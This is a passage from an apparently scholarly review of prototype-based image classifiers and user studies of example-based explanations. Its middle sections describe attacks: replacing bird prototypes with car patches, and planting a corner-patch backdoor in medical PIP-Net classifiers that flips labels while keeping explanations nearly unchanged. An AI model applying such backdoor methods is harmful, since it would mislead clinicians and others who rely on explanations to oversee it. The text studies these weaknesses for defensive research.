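ProtoPNet first passes a photograph through a convolutional network, which turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 latent vectors, one for each patch of the image. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a latent vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network then labels the photograph in four steps:

1. Measure the distance d between every patch and every prototype.
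2. Turn each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. Keep only the highest score that each prototype reaches anywhere in the image. This is the prototype's activation.
4. For each species, multiply the activations by that species' weights and add up the results. The species with the highest total is the label.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores about 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a woodpecker's head from the training set with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched another prototype with a score of 4.392. The user sees each patch of the new image beside the training patch it matched.

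Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It penalises the network when no patch of an image is close to a prototype of the image's own species, or when any patch is close to a prototype of another species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its species, so that every prototype comes from a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement cannot change a correct label if the prototypes move only slightly and the label's score is far enough ahead of the others. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those that connect a prototype with other species towards zero. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

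Prototype networks appear to meet Dodge's standard of soundness, because the similarity scores produce the label. Anyone with all 2,000 activations and their weights could recalculate the totals. But nobody wants to read 2,000 comparisons, so the usual display shows only the prototypes with the highest activations.

### A royal beak with two labels

Soria and colleagues use an invented network to show what such a short list can leave out. The network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins, using four patches per image and five prototypes. Training does not name the prototypes, so their names are only for the reader's benefit.

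| Prototype | Scores in the four patches | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emperor's beak | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Emperor's yellow neck patch | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3. Black back and white belly | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Royal's beak | 0, 1, 2, 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 5. Royal's yellow crests | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals for the two species are

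$$\text{emperor}=10\cdot1+10\cdot3+7\cdot1=47,$$
$$\text{royal}=5\cdot1+10\cdot8+15\cdot2=115,$$

so the label is "royal". If the display shows only the most active prototype, the user sees a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8, which looks like a good reason for the label.

Suppose another image has activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The total for "royal" is still 115, but the total for "emperor" rises to 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the label is "emperor". The most active prototype is still the royal penguin's beak, with the same score of 8, so the same example accompanies both labels. In the second image, two emperor prototypes with slightly lower activations outweigh the beak, much as drivers A and C could outvote the driver nearest to the query.

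In this case, showing a second prototype would reveal the difference, because the emperor's neck patch has an activation of 3 in the first image and 7 in the second. Soria and colleagues wanted to know how many prototypes a display needs in general to determine the label.

### Adding prototypes until no other label can win

Their broad definition of an abductive explanation allows any condition that the query meets and that guarantees its label. In an abductive latent explanation, the condition concerns the image's latent representation instead of its pixels. A list of the k most active prototypes corresponds to such a condition if it forces the label. The condition is that the listed prototypes have exactly the activations shown, and that no other prototype has a higher activation than the lowest on the list. An algorithm finds the shortest list of this kind:

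1. List the most active prototype.
2. For each rival label, find the activations that would favour it most within these limits. An unlisted prototype gets the highest value allowed if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted label. Otherwise, it gets zero.
3. If no rival can beat the predicted label even then, stop. Otherwise, add the next most active prototype to the list and check again.

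For the first penguin, the list starts with the royal's beak at 8, and the other four activations could be anything from 0 to 8. The values that most favour "emperor" are 8 for prototypes 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the royal's crests. These give totals of 216 for "emperor" and 120 for "royal", so the beak alone does not guarantee the label.

The algorithm therefore adds the emperor's neck patch at 3, which also limits every unlisted activation to 3. In the worst case, prototypes 1 and 3 reach 3 and the crests stay at 0, which gives totals of 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal". The label "royal" is now guaranteed. The full explanation is that the royal's beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3, and nothing else scores more than 3.

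One of the two displayed prototypes counts towards the wrong species, which might puzzle a user. It is listed because it shows how weak the evidence for the emperor is and limits the prototypes that the user cannot see. As with the list of nearest drivers, much of the guarantee comes from the claim about everything left out.

The check needs only additions and comparisons, not a solver. Another version by Soria and colleagues uses the distances between prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. So each patch-prototype pair the program lists can narrow the possible scores of other prototypes. The program adds pairs until the label is certain, then removes any it doesn't need.

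### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class. These are the average lengths of the lists that guarantee the label:

| Dataset | Prototypes allocated | All images | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None in sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
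| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Nobody could take in 239 comparisons for a single bird, and on CIFAR-100 an explanation includes most of the network's prototypes. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations this long are arguably not interpretable, but they see this as a finding about the networks rather than a fault of their method.

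Wrong labels needed longer lists than correct ones on every dataset where the sample included wrong labels. This is probably because wrong labels tend to win by less, so the algorithm must limit the unlisted prototypes more tightly to rule out every other label. The gap is very large in the version that uses distances. For birds, a correct label needed 671 pairs on average, while a wrong one needed all 98,000 possible pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a large explanation as a warning that the network may be wrong. A small lead in the class scores might give a similar warning with much less computation.

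### A comparison of five architectures

In 2026, Soria and colleagues applied the method to several of ProtoPNet's successors. These are the results for the top-k lists on the CUB200 birds:

| Network | Accuracy | Average list | Share of the network's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 16% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 5% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 31% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 3% |
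| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2% |

PIP-Net has the shortest lists. Each number in its latent vectors serves as a prototype, and a softmax makes the scores in each patch add up to 1. Its final weights are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero, so most prototypes cannot raise a given rival class's score. Soria and colleagues conclude that networks with sparse, non-negative weights suit formal explanation better.

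They also warn against comparing the raw counts. These networks still had all their prototypes, whereas developers often shorten the lists after training by pruning or merging redundant ones. By a fairer measure, the share of prototypes used, PIP-Net's advantage over ProtoPNet shrinks from about 17-fold to 7-fold, and ProtoPool, which has only about 220 prototypes, does worst. PIP-Net was also slightly less accurate than ProtoPNet and four percentage points less accurate than TesNet.

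The ranking changes with the dataset too. On Oxford Pets, PIP-Net's top-k lists were longer than ProtoPNet's, averaging 131 prototypes compared with 99. A different algorithm, which starts with every prototype that carries weight for the predicted label, reduced PIP-Net's average to 30. Some of the variation may come from training. The ProtoPNet in the 2025 experiments was about as accurate on birds as the one in 2026, but its lists averaged 239 prototypes instead of 314.

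### Do most ProtoPNet explanations mislead?

In their 2025 paper, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading, because those explanations show a fixed number of prototypes, while the average list length exceeds ten on every dataset except MNIST. By "misleading" they mean that another input could fit the same explanation and get a different label.

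An average doesn't show what is true of nearly all images. For correctly labelled cars, the average is 12.3, which could come from nine images that need 8 prototypes and one that needs 51. The 2026 results suggest that list lengths can be this uneven. PIP-Net's lists for birds have an average length of 18 and a standard deviation of 38, so a minority of very long lists must pull the average up.

The check can also fail when no image with the listed activations would get a different label, because it lets each unlisted activation take any value up to the limit, regardless of the others. The royal's beak failed as an explanation because of a pattern in which both emperor prototypes and the royal's beak score 8 while the royal's crests score zero. Perhaps no photograph produces that pattern, and the second penguin doesn't show that one can, since Soria and colleagues invented its activations.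 So although a successful check proves that the label must follow, a failed one doesn't prove that a real image could get a different label.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that many of the patterns that made the top-k check fail could never occur. The network for this dataset has a single patch per image, so the two versions of the method can be compared directly. For correct labels, the top-k lists average 36.9 prototypes and the distance-based lists average 6.6. A single patch cannot be close to two prototypes that are far apart, and only the distance-based version takes this into account. Its shorter lists may include prototypes from outside the top ten, so they do not prove that the original display was enough.

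The experiments show that a short list of prototypes usually does not guarantee the label, which weakens the claim that these networks are interpretable by design. To show that the explanations actually mislead, someone would have to find real images that share the displayed prototypes and scores but have different labels.

### What the displayed patch leaves out

Even a complete list would show the user pictures, while the network compares latent vectors. Chen and colleagues choose each picture by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph, then drawing the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the top 5% of values. The rectangle shows where in the grid the match was strongest, but it may not contain all the pixels responsible. Each convolutional layer mixes information from neighbouring areas, so a latent patch can depend on parts of the image far outside the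 rectangle.

Several tests of these patches exist. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) cites a study by Xu-Darme and colleagues on how faithfully different methods draw the patch, and one by Sacha and colleagues that tests whether the patch is in the right place by making small changes to images. *OPAL* (2026) uses two measures that rely on labelled bird parts. A prototype is consistent if it keeps matching the same part, such as the wing, in different photographs of its species. It is stable if it still matches that part when random noise is added to the photograph. Removing two components of the OPAL network, one that keeps its prototypes distinct and one that ties each to a single region, made both measures much worse but left accuracy unchanged, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a prototype keeps the same meaning.

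In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed one experiment to test whether patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and another to test the converse.

In the first, they took a correctly labelled bird and a prototype that matched its head. They then searched for faint noise that would make the same prototype match another part of the bird, such as its stomach. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range, which is too little for people to see. They tried this on 200 photographs with each of two networks. The noise could move at least one of the five most active prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with the other. In the examples they show,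 the label stayed correct but the explanation became absurd.

Such noise has to be designed, but the second experiment used a fault that could easily occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint marks in an image. The networks' accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% on the original, uncompressed photographs. The similarity scores also dropped sharply, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

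The networks had evidently learned to use the marks left by compression. But their explanations still showed heads and wings, with no sign that the file format mattered. The same thing could happen in medicine if most images of a disease came from one hospital's scanner. A doctor might find it much harder than a birdwatcher to notice that the matches made no sense.

### Car headlights and hidden triggers

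Baniecki and Biecek went further and replaced the prototypes altogether. They trained ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet that uses a vision transformer, to recognise birds. They then replaced the bird prototypes with the car-photograph patches whose latent vectors were closest to them, and fine-tuned the network. The accuracy of the two larger networks fell only from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 87.2% to 85.7%. The smallest network's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

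The altered network could recognise the least auklet, a seabird, mainly by its eye's resemblance to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Some matches look more reasonable, such as black wings with black car doors, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to read sense into such pairs, including the ordinary ones. People would be less likely to notice prototypes from the wrong birds than a headlight. When Baniecki and Biecek used prototypes from 13 bird species outside the dataset, the two larger networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

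The attack requires full access to the network, so it provides little evidence about how often ordinary prototypes mislead. But it shows that a network can be accurate with prototypes unrelated to what it classifies. After training, the network computes the final label from the latent vectors and weights, without using the photograph associated with each vector.

In another attack, Baniecki and Biecek hid a trigger in PIP-Net networks that classify medical images. They added a small patch to a corner of training images and reversed the labels, so a benign skin lesion with the patch was labeled "malignant". They also trained the network to give an image almost the same latent representation with and without the patch, which keeps the explanation almost the same too. One of the skin-lesion networks kept its accuracy of about 87.5% on normal images, and the patch changed its predicted label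 91% of the time. On average, the mismatch between the original and altered explanations was only 1.3 times as large for images with the patch as for images without it.

These real images have nearly the same explanation but different labels, and Soria and colleagues' check could not produce such examples. But because the networks were trained to behave this way, they show that an explanation can hide a deliberate fault, not that explanations usually do.

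Some researchers hoped that prototypes would make a network harder to attack, because an attacker would have to manipulate the explanation as well as the label. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested how well a ballot-reading prototype network withstood attackers with no access to its parameters. Judged by accuracy alone, it was as vulnerable as ordinary networks. The experiment did not test whether the explanations would have alerted an election official to the attack.

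### Attempts to repair the match

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two standard remedies. The first was adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. It cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% on the other. But accuracy on normal photographs fell sharply, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively.

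The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. The researchers compressed each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species, so that the compression marks could no longer be used to predict the label. Accuracy was 76–78% on the original photographs and 75–77% on the partly compressed set. The similarity scores became steadier but still changed more than a person would expect. This remedy works only for faults that the developers think of in advance.

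Similarly, PIP-Net is trained to give two altered versions of the same image similar latent representations. This should stop patches that look different from sharing a prototype, but it did not prevent the hidden triggers. The network is also supposed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data. But when Baniecki and Biecek tested networks trained on skin lesions and X-rays on photographs of birds, the networks treated about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained.

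Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, limit how much the latent representation can change when the input changes. They aim for a network that meets

$$\|e(x)-e(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for inputs x′ near x, where e(x) is the latent representation of x and L is a constant that the developers choose. Suppose the label stays the same for every latent vector within a distance r of e(x). An input within r/L of x then has a latent vector within r of e(x), so it must get the same label. If r is 0.5 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the label.

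To limit how far the latent representation moves when an image changes slightly, such a network is trained on images with random noise added and penalised whenever the representation moves too far. On handwritten digits, a prototype network trained this way kept an accuracy of about 52.9% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20, while the networks without the limit failed almost completely. Because training tests the limit only at random points, the measured accuracy does not prove that the network is robust.

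Another weakness of the limit is that it keeps similar images close together in the latent space but does not keep different images apart. A network that gave every image the same latent vector would satisfy the limit, even though it could not tell a bird from a car. The method could therefore help against faint noise, but it would not stop a bird's eye from matching a headlight.

Other fixes are meant to give the prototypes a meaning that people can check. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and explains each prototype after training. OPAL instead uses information about the bird's parts during training. Its results on consistency and stability are good, but they come from one dataset, and it needs a second model to find the parts.

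Instead of using prototypes, concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, then use these to choose the label. Baniecki and Biecek argue that nobody could swap the concepts for parts of cars, because training ties each concept to labelled examples. They also argue that a hidden trigger would be easier to spot when the user can compare the named concepts with the image. They did not test these claims in experiments. The original concept bottleneck models need people to label the concepts in the training data, whereas ProtoPNet needs only the species name.

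## What people learn from being shown examples

To find out whether people would notice a hidden trigger, or any other fault, researchers have to let them use the explanation and record what they do. Such experiments have been run on similar cases since 2003. The results look contradictory, partly because the experiments measure four different outcomes.

Suppose the k-NN classifier labels the 80 kg driver "over" and shows her driver A. She may be convinced that the label is right. She may understand the classifier well enough to predict how it would label someone else. She may rely on it appropriately, accepting its correct labels and rejecting its wrong ones. Or she may feel fairly treated. One of these can happen without the others. A well-chosen case can convince her of a wrong label, and in the experiments with apartment prices, people who could predict the model's output were no better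 at catching its mistakes.

### Whether people are convinced

As far as Gates and Leake know, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey ran the first experiment on past cases as explanations, in 2003. They gave 37 people predictions of whether a drinker was over the limit and asked how convincing the predictions were. Each prediction came with a past case, a rule or no explanation. People found the predictions much more convincing with a case than with a rule.

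The 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues tested the idea in hospitals. In one part, 106 experts judged their confidence in the system's advice and whether the displayed case was appropriate. In another, 14 experts judged whether the displayed case or the nearest case better explained the decision. Cases proved useful in all three subject areas the researchers tried. But the display also included a confidence value and text giving the points for and against the advice, so the cases may not account for all of the benefit.

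Gates and colleagues, whose participants trusted the system less when they saw an opposing case, also compared other displays. Each person worked through the same 12 pub visits and saw the nearest case in four forms: alone, with a table of its similarities to the query, with the same comparison in words, or beside the nearest opposing case. After each visit, participants rated whether the explanation gave good information about how the system made decisions, whether it convinced them, and whether they would trust the system in future.

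All four forms scored above the middle of the scale. On the question about good information, 54–58% of people rated the table higher than the opposing case and 23–24% did the reverse. The three forms without an opposing case did not differ significantly from one another, so spelling out the similarities had little detectable benefit.

For about two-thirds of the participants, the system asked its questions one at a time and used the answers to narrow down the search. Gates and colleagues expected people to value seeing some of how the system found the case, but it made no significant difference to any rating. They find this encouraging for systems that measure similarity with a neural network, since an opaque search may not make people think less of the explanation. It is also a reason for caution, because if ratings do not depend on how the system found the case, we cannot use them to detect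 that the case had nothing to do with the label.

Most participants had a background in science or engineering, and everyone knows roughly how alcohol works. Gates and colleagues still expect explanations of similarity to help in more specialised subjects. KLEOR's judges also dealt with blood alcohol when they chose the more convincing of two cases. Much of the evidence that cases convince people therefore comes from one familiar topic.

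### Whether people understand the model

People often say that similar examples are easy to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 11 participants described them as understandable and a fast way to compare applications. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, lists the same advantage, but also lists the drawback that similar examples don't highlight the features the user should compare.

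van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested whether examples that seem easy actually teach people how a system works. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and used a program that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and the temperature. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, another saw two past situations, and a third saw no explanation. The two situations lay on either side of the decision boundary. In one, the same advice had proved correct, and in the other, different advice had.

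After 18 practice situations, participants faced 30 new ones without any advice. They had to predict what the program would advise and name the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor. People who had seen examples were no better than those who had seen no explanation (p = 0.80). Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the predictions.

A hypothetical pair of examples shows why it was hard to name the factor. The program advised a higher dose when the temperature was above 26 °C. Suppose it is 28 °C today, and the display shows a day at 29 °C with the same advice and a day at 24 °C with different advice. The user can't tell whether the threshold is 25 or 27 °C. If the cooler day also involved more exercise, she can't tell whether temperature mattered at all. A rule states both the factor and the threshold. But the experiment gave rules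 an advantage, because the program was a short list of thresholds, and few neural networks could be described so neatly in a sentence.

Participants' sense of how well they understood the system had practically no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007), and only a weak, non-significant correlation with whether they could name the factor. A questionnaire that asks people whether they understand a system may therefore measure something other than understanding.

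Examples have done better in some other tests. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who watched a program drive a simulated racing car. One group saw a typical situation for each of the program's actions, and the other saw no explanation. The group that saw typical situations was better at anticipating when the program would fail, but did not report more confidence overall. The experiment did not test a rule, so it does not show whether one would have worked as well or better.

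In 2021, Kenny, Keane and two co-authors ran larger studies in which 184 people saw similar cases for an opaque model's predictions. According to Gates and colleagues' summary, the cases mainly changed how people thought about the model's misclassifications. The change is not necessarily an improvement, because a similar case can reveal the cause of an error but can also make the error look reasonable.

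Experiments on prototype networks measure different things depending on how the question is worded. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw a prototype and a new photograph with four marked regions, and had to pick the region that the network matched to the prototype, or none of them. The task follows HIVE, a method for evaluating visual explanations that Kim and colleagues published in 2022. The correct answer depends on what the network did, so the task tests whether people can predict the network's behavior.

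*ProtoSSL* (2026) instead asks whether a prototype heart trace is a convincing match for a patient's trace, using wording adapted from a study by Davoodi and colleagues. This tests whether the match is medically plausible. The network that matched an auklet's eye to a car's headlight would do badly on a similar question, even though its display accurately reflected what the network did. A network that displayed heads and wings but relied on compression marks could do well.

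*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to image networks that are already trained, also includes a prediction test. People saw a photograph with explanations for the network's top two labels, and they did better than chance at working out which one the network had chosen.

### Whether people rely on the right answers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, so counting how often people agree with a system is not enough to measure it. Someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is right 90% of the time will do well without having made that distinction.

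In van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, with 45 new participants, the diabetes program gave correct advice only two-thirds of the time. For example, temperatures above 26 °C called for a higher dose, but the program took the heat into account only above 31 °C. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover where the program went wrong. They then made 30 more decisions with the program's advice, which came with a rule, a pair of examples or no explanation, depending on their group.

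People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001), but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Rules had a similar but weaker effect on how often people followed the advice, though the difference between rules and examples was not significant. The examples may have been persuasive because the display always included a past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, even when the current advice was wrong.

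Whether this persuasion does harm depends on how accurate the user is without the program. Suppose that, out of 30 decisions, one person would get 24 right on her own, another would get 15 right, and the program gets 20 right. If an explanation led both people to follow all its advice, the first would get four fewer right and the second five more. Their average could show almost no change. The same explanation would help nearly everyone if the program got 29 right.

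A similar problem appeared with images in another test from *EPIC*. People shown prototype explanations were confident in the network's correct labels but struggled to identify the wrong ones. The paper notes that earlier studies found the same pattern with other kinds of explanation.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent test on professionals. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated how many days old a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetus. Each clinician judged 65 images without help, 65 with a prototype network's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and the network's explanation. The clinicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

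| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Agreement with the network | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The estimate clearly helped, which is unsurprising because the network's average error was only 9.4 days. Neither the further drop of 1.4 days with the explanation nor the change in agreement was statistically significant, but confidence rose significantly. Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians relied on the network when its estimate was better than theirs, or ignored it when it was worse. They did so 66% of the time without explanations and 69% with them, which was also not a significant difference.

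The experiment does not prove that the explanations were useless on average, because ten clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The same ten took part in every stage, but the researchers compared the stages with a statistical test meant for separate groups, which usually makes a small improvement harder to detect.

The averages also hide large differences between clinicians. One agreed with the network 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would improve. Nicolson and colleagues suspect some clinicians lost trust because the network's comparisons did not match their own way of judging an image. By the end, the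 group was less willing to use such programs at work.

### Examples with the differences worked out

Estate agents usually value a house by taking the price of a similar one and adjusting it for each difference between the two. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built explanations that work the same way and tested them on 330 people recruited online. Participants used one to four similar examples to estimate house prices or salaries, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

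One group saw only the examples. Another also saw a straight-line formula fitted to them, and a third saw each example's value adjusted in a single step by a simple linear model. The fourth group saw the value adjusted one feature at a time. For one example house, reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet took $76,800 off the price, improving the condition by one grade added $2,800, and so on until every feature matched the house in question. These amounts were based on the AI model's predictions at each step, so the effect of a given change could vary across a feature's range.

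The group with feature-by-feature adjustments made significantly smaller errors than the others and gave narrower ranges. The other three groups did not differ, so adding a formula or a rough adjustment to the examples was no better than showing the examples alone. People also made smaller errors with two examples than with one, but their errors grew again between three examples and four. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they rated the explanations, so ratings alone would not have shown the advantage of feature-by-feature adjustments.

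This is good evidence that plain examples leave out information people can use, but weaker evidence about understanding. The last adjusted price is close to what the AI model would predict for the house, so participants could do well by copying it. In a smaller, earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, one participant who saw single-step adjustments checked only that they went in a sensible direction, then followed the final price. Another became convinced that the prices were reliable and grew tired of opening the table of steps.

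That smaller study also showed one way that examples can expose a model's errors. Participants saw each similar house's real price beside the AI model's prediction. One participant noticed that the model had priced all of them too low and so raised the estimate for the new house. This method failed when the model had priced some of the similar houses too high and others too low.

### Whether people judge a decision fair

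In 2018, Binns and colleagues asked people to judge decisions that went against an applicant for car insurance or a loan. They compared four styles of explanation: a similar past customer, a change that would have altered the decision, how strongly each feature counted, and statistics about groups of people. According to the passage Dodge quotes, people found the decision less appropriate and the process less fair when they were shown a similar case than when they were told what change would have altered the decision. In the loan scenarios, they also thought applicants deserved the outcome less.

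Leake's objection that accidents are too random for reasoning from similar cases applies to the insurance scenarios, but not directly to the loan result. Leake also notes, for both results, that the effect appeared mainly when the same person saw several styles and could compare them, so it may matter less for a system that offers only one. The complaint could still be right, because someone who has never seen an explanation of what would have changed the decision may not realise that it is missing.

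Dodge and four co-authors repeated the comparison in 2019 with a real model that predicted reoffending. Participants again judged the explanations based on similar people to be the least fair. Some said these explanations told them little about how the program reached its conclusion. Others thought there were too few identical people to justify a decision, or that too few of them had reoffended. One objected that the program compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom a little over half had reoffended. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, two different outcomes would have reversed the majority.

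The objection was sound, and in the 16% of test items with self-refuting explanations, not even a majority supported the label. The participants saw how weak the evidence was because the display gave the numbers, and they would have missed this if it had shown only a single matching offender.

A low rating for fairness therefore need not count against an explanation. The ratings changed with the style of explanation as well as the decision, so a developer who chose the style with the best ratings might remove the information that had made people object. These studies do show that people do not always find a similar case reassuring, even though it is easy to understand.

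### Why the results conflict

Dodge and Leake disagree about similar cases partly because they cite studies of different outcomes. Dodge relies mostly on the two studies of fairness and on van der Waa and colleagues, who measured understanding and reliance. Leake cites the experiments of 2003 and 2006, in which people found cases convincing or useful. Both sets of results can be right. Van der Waa and colleagues' participants followed a program that was often wrong, which is the strongest evidence that examples persuade people and also evidence against using them.

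The task matters too. Most people can see why comparing someone with a heavier man who drank less makes a good argument in a case about blood alcohol, but not what one borrower's case can prove about another's. Zhang and colleagues' participants made smaller errors on house prices than on salaries, which fits Leake's view that houses are a good subject for reasoning from similar cases. However, researchers asked participants in the blood-alcohol studies whether they were convinced, and asked those in the loan and reoffending studies about fairness. Comparing the results therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the question.

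Another reason is how often the AI is right, and whether people can tell. The ultrasound network was much more accurate than the clinicians, so following it more was usually sensible. The diabetes program was wrong a third of the time. In Gates and colleagues' experiment, about half of the predictions were wrong, and whether a prediction was correct significantly affected all three ratings. The ratings seemed to be lower for wrong predictions, but the researchers do not claim this.

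Opposing cases are evidence against the label, so it would be odd if they made people more convinced of it. Their effect on understanding is less clear. Gates and colleagues cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues on blood alcohol, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of the system slightly more than causal explanations did. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people who saw counterfactuals understood the information about the AI less well than people who saw no explanation.

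van der Waa and colleagues showed a supporting and an opposing situation together, so their results cannot say which one persuaded people. To separate the two, an experiment would need one group with only supporting cases, one with only opposing cases, one with both and one with neither. It would also have to count acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately, since a display that makes people accept more of both has not helped them tell the difference.

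### How many explanations researchers have tested on people

In 2019, Keane and Kenny wrote of "the embarrassment of user testing". In their survey of twin systems, they found fewer than five papers that adequately tested whether cases made the models easier to interpret. A fair summary is fewer than five out of several dozen, since they read 90 papers in full and found 34 that described a twin system. Others often compare the figure with all 1,102 papers in the survey, which makes the record look even worse than it was, because Keane and Kenny checked most of those only by title and abstract.

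Tests with people were also rare for systems that actually reason from cases. Gates and Leake examined 16 projects on explaining such systems and found that five included such tests. Two were the 2003 test with 37 participants and the 2006 test with hospital experts. The other three involved 12, 11 and 2 people.

The count is out of date, because Kenny and Keane's studies with 184 people came two years after it, and the experiments on ultrasound, simulated driving and prototype images have followed. These added tests have not made the results more consistent. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies on explanations of all kinds, which found that results for trust, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

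Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of participants. In one prompt, the model must pretend to be a person with some technical knowledge. It receives an AI prediction about a census record, along with the two nearest training records and their true and predicted labels. Simulated participants could help researchers discard poor displays before recruiting anyone. But the ten clinicians reacted to the same explanations in opposite ways, and simulated participants would have to reproduce that variety before their answers could replace those of real people.
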